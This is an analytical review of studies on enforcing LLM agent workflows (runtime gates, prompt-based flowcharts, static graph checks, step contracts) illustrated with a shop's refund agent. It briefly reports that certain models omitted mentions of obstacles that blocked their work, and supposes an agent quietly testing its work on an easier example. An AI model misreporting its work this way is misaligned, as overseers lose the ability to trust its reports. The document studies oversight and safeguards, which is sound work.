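Wang and colleagues used their language AgentSPEX to compare a workflow described in the prompt with the same workflow enforced by software. On five of their seven benchmarks, they ran three versions of the agent on the same model. The plain version received all the necessary information in a single prompt and reasoned step by step. The workflow-in-prompt version, which they call ReAct, also received the text of the AgentSPEX workflow, but could interpret it freely and choose which tools to call. In the enforced version, the runtime carried out the workflow one operation at a time.

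| Benchmark | Questions | Model | Plain prompt | Workflow in prompt | Enforced | Enforced minus workflow in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench (college chemistry) | 213 | GPT-5 | 85.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% | 2.8 ± 3.0 |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | GPT-5 | 82.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% | 1.9 ± 3.4 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 90 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 5.5 ± 5.9 |
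| ELAIPBench (understanding AI papers) | 403 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 37.2% | 33.8% | 43.7% | 9.9 ± 3.4 |
| WritingBench (writing, graded by a model) | 120 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 79.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | GPT-5 | 94.6%; 99.6% with Python | Not tested | 100% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 500 | Average of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, high reasoning effort | Two other agents: 76.2% and 74.6% | Not tested | 77.1% | – |

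AgentSPEX has the highest score in every row, but given the sample sizes, chance may explain some of its leads. The figures after ± are approximate standard errors, calculated as √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of questions. Chance alone often produces a difference of one standard error and occasionally one of two standard errors.

On ChemBench, Wang and colleagues drew ten questions from each of nine areas. The enforced version answered 75 of the 90 correctly, the plain prompt 71 and the workflow in the prompt 70. The gain is therefore four or five answers, less than one standard error. (The paper gives 5.5 points as the gain over the stronger baseline, but that is the gap to the weaker one. The gap to the plain prompt is 4.4 points.)

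The gains on SciBench and StemEZ, six and four answers over the workflow in the prompt, are no more conclusive on their own. Across the three chemistry tests, the software-enforced workflow gave 455 correct answers out of 519, compared with 440 for the workflow in the prompt. The difference is 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.1, which is weak evidence of a small benefit.

ELAIPBench is the exception. The enforced version got about 40 more of the 403 questions right than the workflow in the prompt, a difference of nearly three standard errors. It beat the plain prompt by 6.5 points, a little under two standard errors. These standard errors are calculated as if each version had answered different questions. Since they all answered the same ones, a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise. But the questions come from only 137 papers, and an agent that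 misreads a paper may get every question about it wrong, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

Wang and colleagues also note that on ELAIPBench the model scored lower with the workflow in the prompt than with the plain prompt. They suggest that the model had to interpret the workflow while thinking about the problem, and that the runtime handles the interpretation instead. This is plausible, but the drop was 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.4. On ChemBench the drop was a single question, and on SciBench and StemEZ the workflow in the prompt did better than the plain prompt by four questions each.

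The remaining two benchmarks have no workflow-in-prompt version and can't isolate enforcement at all. For AIME, the comparison figures come from OpenAI, and the lead over GPT-5 with Python amounts to about a tenth of a problem. For SWE-bench Verified, the comparison is with two separately designed agents, and the average hides a reversal:

| Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
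| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2% | 77.0% |

Live-SWE-agent fixed four more bugs than AgentSPEX out of 500 with Opus 4.5, but 29 fewer with Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues interpret AgentSPEX's steadier results as evidence that agents handle a change of model poorly when their prompts and control logic are mixed into Python code. One agent's decline is weak evidence for this, especially since mini-SWE-agent's score fell by only 1.2 points, which is well within chance.

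The seven benchmarks measure whether an agent produces correct answers, good writing or working software. None measures whether the agent broke a rule, so a shop can't use them to find out how often its agent would skip an approval.

### Enforcement or a shorter conversation?

Even the ELAIPBench gain may come from shorter inputs rather than enforcement. In an AgentSPEX `task`, the model receives only what the workflow passes to it, whereas the workflow-in-prompt version kept everything in one growing conversation. ELAIPBench's questions are about full-length research papers, and models tend to perform worse as their input grows. Wang and colleagues suggest that controlling the context helped on ELAIPBench and ChemBench.

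Running the workflow with `step` operations would separate the two explanations, because the runtime would still impose the order but the model would carry the full history. If the gain remained, enforcement would explain it, and if it disappeared, the shorter conversations would. The paper reports no such run. The gain may also come from extra computation, if taking the model through every operation makes it use more on each question than it otherwise would.

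Which explanation is right matters for the shop, because if short conversations produced the gain, the shop could get the same benefit by summarising the customer's order for the model, without enforcing a sequence of steps. It may not matter to a developer who just wants better answers about research papers.

### The same rules at four strengths

In a cleaner experiment, published in September 2026 as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han gave every agent the same written rules and varied only how software used its record of which steps were finished, blocked or cancelled.

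The agent manages a procurement project with steps such as choosing a vendor and placing an order. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one halfway through and sets traps, such as mentioning a finished step again under a new work-order number without asking the agent to redo it. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should, repeats only what the user orders it to repeat, and does nothing else. Zhang and colleagues scored episodes by matching codes exactly, with no model as judge.

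The experiment had four arrangements. In the weakest, the agent had only its instructions and the conversation. The second added a correct checklist on every turn, the third instead added a direct instruction such as "already done", and the fourth added the same instruction plus a gate that refused forbidden steps. Each cell below gives the success rate over 128 episodes, first for projects with 10 steps and then for projects with 15.

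| | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38%, 50% | 80%, 63% | 25%, 32% |
| Checklist | 55%, 59% | 80%, 88% | 32%, 36% |
| Instruction on each turn | 84%, 87% | 88%, 95% | 68%, 75% |
| Instruction and gate | 98%, 98% | 95%, 93% | 98%, 97% |

Correct information alone helped little when models didn't reason before each turn. In one episode, the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it again. In the shop, the equivalent would be a model that reads "refund paid" in the order record and pays the refund again.

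Most of the improvement came before any enforcement. For the larger model without reasoning, telling it what the record implied raised success on 10-step projects from 55% to 84%, and the gate added another 14 points. Part of that last gain depends on the scoring, because the main method counts a booking code as a booking even when the agent cites it while explicitly declining to book. Under a second method that accounts for this, the larger model's results with and without the gate were no longer statistically distinguishable. With reasoning switched on, they weren't distinguishable under the main method either.

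The gate's near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of how well the agent behind it performs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program that tried to book every request would score 99% behind the same gate. This is good news for a shop worried about double payments, since the safeguard doesn't depend on the model. The test's design also made this result likely, because most of the traps are mistakes that the gate can recognise from its record.

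The gate works only if its record is right. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the record at random, about 0.8 errors per episode cut success from 98% to 72%, and about 1.9 cut it to 41%. The gate also can't make an agent act. Of the 68 steps that the larger model missed in the enforced runs, the gate had wrongly blocked 35, the agent declined 17 that were allowed, and 16 were bookings with a wrong code.

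Another weak point is the model call that decides which step the user means. In the main experiment, the requests followed fixed templates and this call was almost always right. After another model reworded the requests, the call still agreed with the script about 97.7% of the time, which is roughly one mistake per 44-turn episode. When it picks the wrong step, an agent that follows instructions well will follow the wrong ones. On the 64 episodes compared, success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, and success with instructions alone fell from 92% to 58%, slightly below the 61% for the checklist.

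Zhang and colleagues then tried the gate on two outside benchmarks, with opposite results. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which test customer-service agents against a written policy, the gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but showing the model the relevant state without enforcing anything raised it to 52%. With the gate, no change to a booking broke the compiled rules, and the share of episodes with any wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted a forbidden change.

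PM-Bench tests whether an agent notices that the moment for a planned action has come. Software has no record it can check for this, so a model has to judge it from free text. The larger model scored 77% when it was shown its list of intentions, and 70% to 72% with the gates. The smaller model scored 63% with the conversation alone, and 55% when the gate enforced a separate model call's judgement of which actions were due. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

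The shop's rules divide the same way. The database records whether an order has already been refunded, so a gate can check that reliably. Deciding whether a customer is disputing a charge means interpreting their language. If the software enforces one model call's answer to that question, the answer can still be wrong, and the main model can't correct it.

### A flowchart that worked better in the prompt

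The strongest result against enforced workflows comes from Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They wrote flowcharts for booking travel (14 nodes), troubleshooting Zoom (14 nodes) and processing insurance claims (55 nodes). One version of the agent had the whole flowchart in its prompt and followed it without outside control. In the other, the Python framework LangGraph moved the agent from node to node. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and talked to a simulated customer. Each version had 200 conversations per flowchart.

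A second Claude model call scored each conversation without being told which version had produced it. Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure. The LangGraph version failed in 24% of travel conversations, 9% of Zoom conversations and 17% of insurance conversations, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the version with the flowchart in the prompt. These gaps all exceed three standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. Bias in the judge could explain them, because a Claude model may give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely. When GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations, the prompt version's advantage in naturalness mostly disappeared, but it still scored higher on completing the procedure, using the customer's information correctly and staying consistent.

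Two features of the LangGraph version explain much of this. At each node, the model saw only that node's instructions. At each branch, an extra model call read the conversation and chose the next node, and LangGraph enforced that choice even when it was wrong. In the insurance flowchart, a wrong choice at the start led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision about coverage. Other conversations looped. Dennis and colleagues expect similar problems in any system built this way.

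One of the paper's examples is less convincing. The paper blames the framework for an agent that treated a €2,600 travel budget as the total for four people instead of the amount per person. But in the printed excerpt, the simulated customer calls it "€2600 total" before correcting itself, and that wording would have misled any agent.

The agents had no tools, so there was no payment to hold back and no database to consult. Dennis and colleagues say that workflows with tools, or with weaker models, may still benefit from a framework. Their result bears on the conversational part of the shop's agent, where the model asks what happened and responds to the customer's mood. It has little to do with `amount > 100`, which the runtime decides by comparing two numbers. (Cost is mixed. The LangGraph version made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many model calls, but the version with the flowchart in the prompt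 cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included the whole flowchart.)

This experiment and the one by Zhang and colleagues enforced different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues left the agent its instructions and the entire conversation, and added a gate that could refuse an action when the agent attempted it. The LangGraph version took the overall procedure away from the model and had another model choose the route. AgentSPEX is somewhere in between, because it also hides earlier conversation but lets the person writing the workflow choose what to pass on. Together, the three suggest that a shop should let the model read the whole refund procedure and have software enforce it at the point of payment.

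### What wording alone can do

Developers who keep a workflow in the prompt must still choose a format. *FlowBench* (2024) presents the same workflow knowledge as prose, Python-style code, and flowcharts written in a text notation. It describes prose as expressive but often ambiguous, code as precise but harder for users to read and edit, and flowcharts as a compromise. According to *PolicyGuide*, the FlowBench experiments found that even strong models had trouble following the workflows reliably. *PGPO* (2025) favours pseudocode plans over prose plans, but it compares them as training data for agents, so its results don't show which format a developer should use when prompting a model that is already trained.

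The text's content can matter more than its format. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their project test without the sentence that says each step should happen only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model they used, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes with reasoning on. Adding the sentence raised this to 32 of 32, with no checklist, instructions or gate. A perfect score on only 32 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten, which would be far too high for payments. With reasoning off, adding the sentence increased the model's successes only from 4 to 11.

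Zhang and colleagues also asked the larger Qwen model, without reasoning, to keep its own list of finished steps, which the software showed it on every turn. Nothing checked the list for mistakes, but the model succeeded in 70% of the 10-step projects, compared with 55% when it got a checklist that was always correct. They suggest that writing down the state of a task influences a model's behaviour more than reading it does. The model still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes.

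OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's November 2026 models more often failed, in two tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar admission from the models' safety documentation. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its widely used programming agent, substantially reduces these omissions.

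This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't compare the product with an enforced alternative. Still, an enforced workflow probably couldn't do much about most such omissions. A runtime could attach a list of failed tool calls to every report, which would reveal the missing file. But the list would not reveal that the agent had tested its work on an easier example without saying so, because every tool call in that run would have succeeded.

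## What can be checked before the agent runs?

A runtime that enforces a workflow also enforces any mistakes in it. If a developer at the shop adds a special route for loyal customers and forgets to include the approval step, the runtime will follow that route every time, and the shop may not notice until a loyal customer claims $500. Testing catches the mistake only if a test takes the new route. A static check, which examines the workflow without running the agent, can cover every route, because a workflow of a dozen steps is small enough for software to search completely.

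In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present a tool that does this for workflows written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. They acknowledge that the algorithms are standard and that researchers on business processes have long run similar checks. Their contribution is software that converts each framework's own objects into a common graph format, so developers don't have to describe the workflow again for the checker. They estimate that describing an email workflow with eight nodes for a general-purpose checker takes about 60 handwritten lines.

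### Six checks on a graph

In Agentproof, every node of a workflow graph has a kind, such as entry, exit, tool, model call, router or human, and every edge has a kind, such as direct or conditional. Each tool node also lists the names of its tools. The graph contains no prompts, amounts or customer messages.

Some checks search forward from the entry. The software notes every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on until it finds nothing new. It handles each node and edge once, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long.

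| Check | What must hold | How software tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable exits | A path leads from the entry to every exit | Search forward from the entry and look for each exit |
| An exit from every reachable node | Wherever the agent can get to, a path leads on to an exit | Search backwards from the exits and compare with the forward search |
| No dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | Scan the nodes |
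| Router edges | Every edge that leaves a router is conditional | Scan the edges |
| Human approval | The graph contains a human node. In a stricter, optional version, every path to a sensitive tool passes through one | Scan the nodes. For the stricter version, delete the human nodes and search forward for the tool |
| Declared tools | Every tool node names at least one tool | Scan the nodes |

The backward search finds loops with no exit. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that cost $47,000 in model calls before anyone noticed. In the paper's reconstruction, one step analyses the material, the next verifies it, and verification always leads back to analysis. The forward search reaches both steps but the backward search reaches neither, so the workflow fails the check. A loop with an exit edge passes, even if the model never judges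 the work good enough to take that edge. LangGraph also limits the number of rounds in a run, but LangChain's *Graph API overview* gives the default limit as 10,007, which allows many model calls.

The basic version of the human approval check is very weak. Suppose a developer adds a `staff_approval` node with an edge to the payment, but forgets to add an edge leading into the approval node. By Agentproof's definitions, this graph passes all six checks, although no refund can ever reach the approval. The stricter version of the approval check would fail this graph.

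### A refund route that skips approval

The stricter check is short enough to write out in full. Assume for the moment that the shop wants approval for every refund, and that its graph has the approval route and the new route for loyal customers:

```python
from collections import deque

edges = {
    "start":          ["look_up_order"],
    "look_up_order":  ["decide_refund"],
    "decide_refund":  ["route"],
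    "route":          ["staff_approval", "loyal_customer"],
    "staff_approval": ["issue_refund", "end"],
    "loyal_customer": ["issue_refund"],
    "issue_refund":   ["end"],
    "end":            [],
}
human = {"staff_approval"}
sensitive = {"issue_refund"}

def path_without_approval():
    queue, seen = deque([["start"]]), {"start"}
    while queue:
        path = queue.popleft()
        if path[-1] in sensitive:
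            return path
        for node in edges[path[-1]]:
            if node not in seen and node not in human:
                seen.add(node)
                queue.append(path + [node])

print(path_without_approval())
```

The search never enters a human node, which has the same effect as deleting it. At `route` it skips `staff_approval`, continues to `loyal_customer` and from there gets to the payment. The program prints:

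```
['start', 'look_up_order', 'decide_refund', 'route', 'loyal_customer', 'issue_refund']
```

Agentproof calls such a path a witness trace. From it, the developer can see that the edge from `loyal_customer` should lead to `staff_approval` instead. After that change, the function returns `None`, which means every path to the payment in this graph goes through approval.

But the shop only wants approval above $100, so its real graph also has an edge from `route` straight to `issue_refund` for small refunds. With that edge, the check fails again:

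```
['start', 'look_up_order', 'decide_refund', 'route', 'issue_refund']
```

This route is legitimate, but the check flags it because the graph contains no amounts, so an edge for refunds of up to $100 looks the same as an edge for any refund. If the loyal-customer mistake is still there too, the search returns the harmless route because it is shorter, and a developer who has learnt to dismiss that false alarm will never see the dangerous route.

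Xavier and colleagues suggest that a future version could take the conditions on edges into account. Until then, the shop can split the refund tool in two. `issue_small_refund` refuses any amount above $100, `issue_large_refund` has no limit, and only the second counts as sensitive:

```python
edges = {
    "start":              ["look_up_order"],
    "look_up_order":      ["decide_refund"],
    "decide_refund":      ["route"],
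    "route":              ["staff_approval", "loyal_customer", "issue_small_refund"],
    "staff_approval":     ["issue_large_refund", "end"],
    "loyal_customer":     ["issue_large_refund"],
    "issue_small_refund": ["end"],
    "issue_large_refund": ["end"],
    "end":                [],
}
sensitive = {"issue_large_refund"}
```

Now the route for small refunds passes, and the program again prints the path through `loyal_customer`. The repair depends on code outside the graph. The check would still pass if `issue_small_refund` accepted $500, so the shop also needs an ordinary test that calls the tool with $101 and checks that the refund is rejected.

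### Rules about the order of events

For other rules, Agentproof has a small language with seven forms, such as "this tool never runs" and "if A happens, B follows within k steps". One form could help with repeated refunds. The shop might require that after paying a refund, the agent looks up the order again before it pays another one, since the old record doesn't show the first payment. In Agentproof's notation the rule is

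```
tool:issue_refund -> F tool:look_up_order
```

where `F` means "at some later point". Agentproof turns the rule into a small finite-state machine, or automaton:

| Current state | After a refund | After a lookup | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Waiting | Ready | Ready |
| Waiting | Violated | Ready | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the workflow has six nodes. It runs from `start` through `look_up_order`, `decide_refund` and `issue_refund` to `anything_else`, where the agent asks whether the customer needs more help. If the customer does, the workflow returns to `decide_refund`; otherwise it goes to `end`.

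A plain search visits each node once, so it can't find a mistake that involves paying twice. Agentproof therefore searches over pairs, each made up of a node and the automaton's state after that node:

1. `start`, ready
2. `look_up_order`, ready
3. `decide_refund`, ready
4. `issue_refund`, waiting
5. `anything_else`, waiting
6. `end`, waiting
7. `decide_refund`, waiting
8. `issue_refund`, violated

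`decide_refund` appears twice because the agent can reach it with or without an earlier payment. The eighth pair is a violation, and the path to it goes once round the loop. If the developer sends the loop back to `look_up_order` instead, the lookup resets the automaton to "ready". The search then reaches the second pair again, finds no new pairs and stops without a violation.

With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, there are at most |V| × |Q| node-state pairs, here 6 × 3 = 18. The automata for single rules are small. A rule that forbids a tool needs two states, and "B within k steps of A" needs k + 2. But joining two rules with "and" multiplies their state counts. Ten three-state rules could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states when joined, whereas checking them one at a time needs 30 in total. The largest search in Xavier and colleagues' evaluation covered 24 pairs.

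In the sixth pair, the run ends while the automaton is still waiting. This isn't a violation, because only a second refund leads to "violated". That is right for the shop's rule, but Xavier and colleagues use the same form to require that a person reviews an email after the agent drafts it. Under their definition, a workflow that drafts one email and ends without any review passes, though it should fail.

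Agentproof's rule language also has no way to refer to the past, so it can't directly express "approval comes before payment". Its own rule for software releases, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after the release. For simple cases, deleting a node is a better way to check order than writing a temporal rule. If the checker deletes `look_up_order` and can still find a path to `issue_refund`, the agent can issue a refund without looking up the order. But Agentproof offers this test only for human nodes.

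### Eighteen workflows written for the test

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows for tasks such as customer support, hiring and incident response, with 5 to 12 nodes each. It found structural defects in five: two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a router with the wrong kind of edge, and one had a tool node without a tool. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human node.

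The paper reports these results as 27% and 55% of the benchmark. The team wrote the workflows itself and deliberately included known mistakes, so the percentages depend on how many it planted and don't estimate how common such defects are in real workflows. Xavier and colleagues say so clearly in their discussion of limits, but their conclusion still refers to the finding that "real-world agent workflow patterns contain structural defects".

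The ten workflows without a human node are an even weaker result, since not every task needs a person's approval. Xavier and colleagues classed the ten warnings as correct, false or arguable. They report one false alarm and a precision of 0.75, excluding the arguable cases, so only three of the ten warnings can have been clearly correct.

In one small example from the evaluation, static checking did better than testing. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random runs of each workflow and checked them against 15 temporal rules. For two common rule types, the static search found every violation that the runs had revealed. It also found a missing human review in a workflow whose ten runs had all avoided the faulty path. All 15 rules fitted the language's seven forms, but the same team had written both the rules and the forms.

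The structural checks are fast enough to be practical. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, and real workflows are far smaller.

### Bugs that developers reported

Chen and colleagues provide field evidence, which Agentproof lacks, from 861 reports in the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They classed 783 of these reports as workflow bugs, defects in how a developer had connected the steps. Only about a quarter of these bugs could be detected from the graph's structure.

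The other three quarters depend on how a step or variable behaves. For example, one step might write the price of the kettle to `amount` while a parallel step writes the postage. The refund is right if the framework adds the two values, but too small if the later value replaces the earlier one. The graph has the same shape in both cases, so Chen and colleagues' tool, APSIS, adds details such as how each variable merges its values and which inputs are mandatory, then searches the graph for 12 patterns of mistakes.

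They tested it on 135 buggy workflows from the reports, each paired with its corrected version:

| Method | Bugs found | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validation | 0% | 0% |
| Separate analyser that uses only the graph's shape | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The second row is the closest available estimate of how many of the bugs checks like Agentproof's would find, although it comes from a different tool. APSIS found more than that even without its behavioural patterns, which account for 46 of the roughly 113 bugs it found. Its structural patterns alone therefore found about half of the 135, but they also compare data types, which Agentproof doesn't do.

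Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that leave a trace in the workflow's static description, so the 84% leaves out bugs that no static check could detect. The zero for the frameworks' own validation also understates what validation catches, because developers rarely report a mistake that validation stops straight away. They just fix it. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, checks each workflow when a program builds it. According to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*, it verifies that every step is reachable from the start, that connected steps use compatible message types and that no edge is a duplicate.

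Validation can also catch less than its documentation suggests. LangGraph's documentation gives orphaned nodes as an example of what it checks for when compiling a graph. Chen and colleagues show a short program in which a developer adds a node but never connects it, and LangGraph compiles the graph without reporting a problem.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows.

### Getting the graph out of the code

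A check can give the wrong result if the graph it searches is wrong. When Agentproof reads a LangGraph program, it identifies the steps that involve a person by looking for "human" in their names. The shop's `staff_approval` lacks that word, so Agentproof would treat it as a model call, leave it in the graph and report the approved route as unapproved. The opposite error is more dangerous. A step called `humanize_reply`, in which a model makes the message friendlier, would count as a person's approval.

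Xavier and colleagues describe better methods and plan to add one of them next, which is to look for the markers LangGraph uses to pause a run for a person. They report perfect detection of nodes and edges, but only on 27 test cases built from simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. They haven't measured how well the extraction works across the variety of real programs.

The edges can be wrong as well. In LangGraph, an ordinary Python function can choose the next step while the agent runs. According to LangChain's reference page for `add_conditional_edges`, the drawn graph shows the function as possibly leading to any node unless the developer lists its destinations. For the shop, this would add an edge from `route` to every payment tool and cause false alarms. A step can also return a `Command` object that names the next step. The developer must declare the permitted destinations for LangGraph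 to draw those edges, so a checker that relies on the drawn graph could miss an undeclared route.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a program's Python source code. The tool recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks, such as the line that creates an agent or the list that gives it tools. It then traces each name back to its definition and builds a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval policies. In the paper's main example, a research agent can transfer work to an operations agent, which has an email tool with the setting `require_approval="always"`. The graph shows the whole path from the research agent to the email tool, including the approval requirement, although no single line of the program describes that path.

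The AgentFlow evaluation used 5,399 projects from GitHub. In a sample of 60, AgentFlow analysed all but one, whose analysis timed out, and recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. An older tool, Agentic Radar, failed on 29 of the 60. These counts measure how much each tool extracted, not how much of it was correct. Across all the projects, the median analysis took 14 seconds.

The main security test looked for paths by which text in a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. In the shop, such a path would run from the customer's complaint to the `amount` of a refund. AgentFlow reported at least one such path in each of 238 projects (4.4%). Two of the researchers then read the code behind 100 reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classed it, for example because it could only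 read a database.

A manual review of the code of 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no AgentFlow report also found nine missed risks. Several of the causes involved custom code, such as a developer's own wrapper around a command, tools attached at runtime, and logic for coordinating agents. AgentFlow works well when developers use a framework's standard constructs and less well when they write their own.

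### Is a declarative file necessary?

If software can extract the graph from code, the shop may not need a declarative file for these checks. APSIS allows a comparison because two of its six frameworks, Flowise and Langflow, are visual editors that export workflows as JSON files, while developers use the other four from program code. Chen and colleagues' rates for each framework imply that APSIS found 32 of 37 bugs (86%) in the exported files and 81 of 98 (83%) in the workflows built with code. It wrongly flagged 6 of the 37 corrected files and 5 of the 98 corrected code workflows. The comparison is rough because the frameworks had different bugs, but it gives no sign that files are easier to check accurately.

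Reading code even has an advantage. In the shop's Microsoft workflow, a developer could give `RefundAgent` the payment function in the surrounding C# program, and a checker that reads only the YAML would miss it. A tool that analyses the whole program might find it. (AgentFlow itself handles only Python.)

The disadvantage is upkeep, because developers have to add support for each framework's constructs to the extraction tool by hand and update it whenever a framework changes. A checker for a published file format needs only one parser. A file can also include information that an extraction tool has to guess. The *Agentproof* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows how to write a graph directly as a list of nodes and edges. The developer marks the review step with `kind=NodeKind.HUMAN`, so its name no longer matters. The same mark could go into ordinary code, though, because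 the checks need a declaration that software can read, whether in a separate file or a Python program.

Some checks need declarations that neither ordinary code nor most agent languages contain. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) describes a method in which designers assemble a workflow from blocks with declared meanings, such as "observe", "assess", "plan" and "enforce", and give each message a type. Twelve rules apply to any workflow made of these blocks. One requires that a strong action, such as banning a user, passes through a single decision point. Another requires that the action targets the right person, so that a ban falls on the reported user, not the one who made the report. A third requires that a banned user can appeal. The shop could use the second rule to check that a refund goes to the customer who bought the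 item, not just whoever is in the chat.

Flandre and colleagues tested their checker on 48 versions of three workflows, two about Wikipedia and one about a social network. Half were correct, and half contained one to three planted errors. The checker made no mistakes on these or on 168 more variants that kept the logic but changed the graph, for example by splitting one agent's work between two. The planted errors violated the same 12 rules that the checker applies, so the perfect score shows that the software applies its rules correctly, as Flandre and colleagues acknowledge. It is not evidence that the rules cover the mistakes people make in practice. The rules also depend on accurate labels, because the checker doesn't test whether a step does what its label says. A designer who marks a raw customer complaint as an "assessment" will satisfy a rule that requires one.

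All of these methods need a workflow with some fixed structure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, counts 15 that check an agent before it runs, and most of those require a finite graph specified in advance. If the shop gives one model a prompt and all the shop's tools, the graph is a single model step with an edge to each tool, whether it comes from a file or an extraction tool. The approval check on that graph can show only that the model is able to pay a refund without asking anyone.

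## Can a specification show that each step will do its job?

A graph search can show that approval comes before payment, but not that the approval was for this order and this amount, because a graph records only which step may follow which. To check that, a developer has to write down what each step needs and what it delivers. A step contract does this with a precondition, which must hold before the step starts, and a postcondition, which should hold when it ends. The idea goes back to Tony Hoare, who in 1969 proposed reasoning about programs in the form {P} S {Q}, meaning that if P holds before S runs, Q holds afterwards.

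### Contracts for the refund steps

The shop's contracts might look like this:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | There is an order number | There is a record with the price paid and any earlier refunds |
| `decide_refund` | There is such a record, and a complaint | The amount is between zero and the price minus earlier refunds |
| `staff_approval` | There is an order number and an amount | There is a refusal, or an approval that names the order and the amount |
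| `issue_refund` | The amount is no more than what remains on the order, and above $100 there is an approval for this order and amount | There is a receipt for the same order and amount |

The contracts fit together if each precondition follows from what the earlier steps guarantee. If the lookup returns the price but leaves out earlier refunds, `decide_refund` will always lack information it needs, and a checker can find this without running the agent. The contracts also handle the $100 limit, which was a problem for the graph search. The route for small refunds needs no approval because its branch condition guarantees an amount of at most $100. The faulty route for loyal customers fails the check because it has no such condition and supplies no approval.

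Programmers call this approach *design by contract*, and it lets people reason about a large program one part at a time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that it doesn't transfer directly to LLM agents, whose instructions are prose and whose behaviour varies from run to run. Writing a postcondition next to a model call doesn't ensure that the output will satisfy it.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) therefore gives every constraint in a contract one of three levels of assurance: prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound. For the shop, "never refund more than the price" could be a sentence in the prompt, a check that software runs before paying, or presumably a limit built into the payment account. It also separates the contract a model call needs from the one the code enforces. A shop that listed both would see which rules depend on the prompt alone.

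### The two layers of Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to check step contracts in advance using Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software can verify. It provides a Lean library for workflows in the AgentSPEX format, and its team overlaps with AgentSPEX's. The library's first two layers examine a workflow before it runs.

The first layer describes the workflow as a graph with typed variables. Each node has an instruction, a kind (such as `task` or `step`), and lists of the variables it reads and writes. Lean searches the graph for unreachable nodes and checks that every variable a node reads is either an initial parameter or the output of an earlier node. In one of the paper's examples, four parallel branches each save a list of search results, and a later step merges the lists. But the workflow omits the operation that passes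 results out of the parallel block, so the later step would have nothing to merge.

The second layer adds the contracts. It builds them from predicates, properties that are either true or false. Some predicates concern a single variable, such as "this variable is valid JSON with these fields". In a workflow for answering questions about research papers, one step produces `snippets`, each with a `text` and a `source`. The next step expects `passages`, each with a `quote` and a page number, plus a `summary`. Both are well-formed JSON, so a person skimming the file could easily miss the mismatch. Lean reports the missing predicate and lists the available ones.

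Other predicates track information that isn't in any variable. In one bug-fixing workflow made up entirely of `task` operations, the verification step needed evidence from the step that made the fix, but it started a fresh conversation without the full details. The shop would have the same problem if a fresh `task` told the model to "consider the damage the customer described above".

Graph-level predicates apply to the whole workflow. For example, one requires a bug-fixing workflow to test the fix before submitting it, possibly over several steps. Another requires a workflow for multiple-choice questions to evaluate the options independently, so that the verdict on option A doesn't influence the verdict on option B.

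### What the proof assumes

No amount of checking can establish in advance that a language model will do what a step asks. Wang and colleagues handle this with an assumption called LLMExec. In slightly simplified notation, it is

```
for every Π:  if Π satisfies pre(s),
              then there is a Π′ = LLM(s, Π) that satisfies post(s)
```

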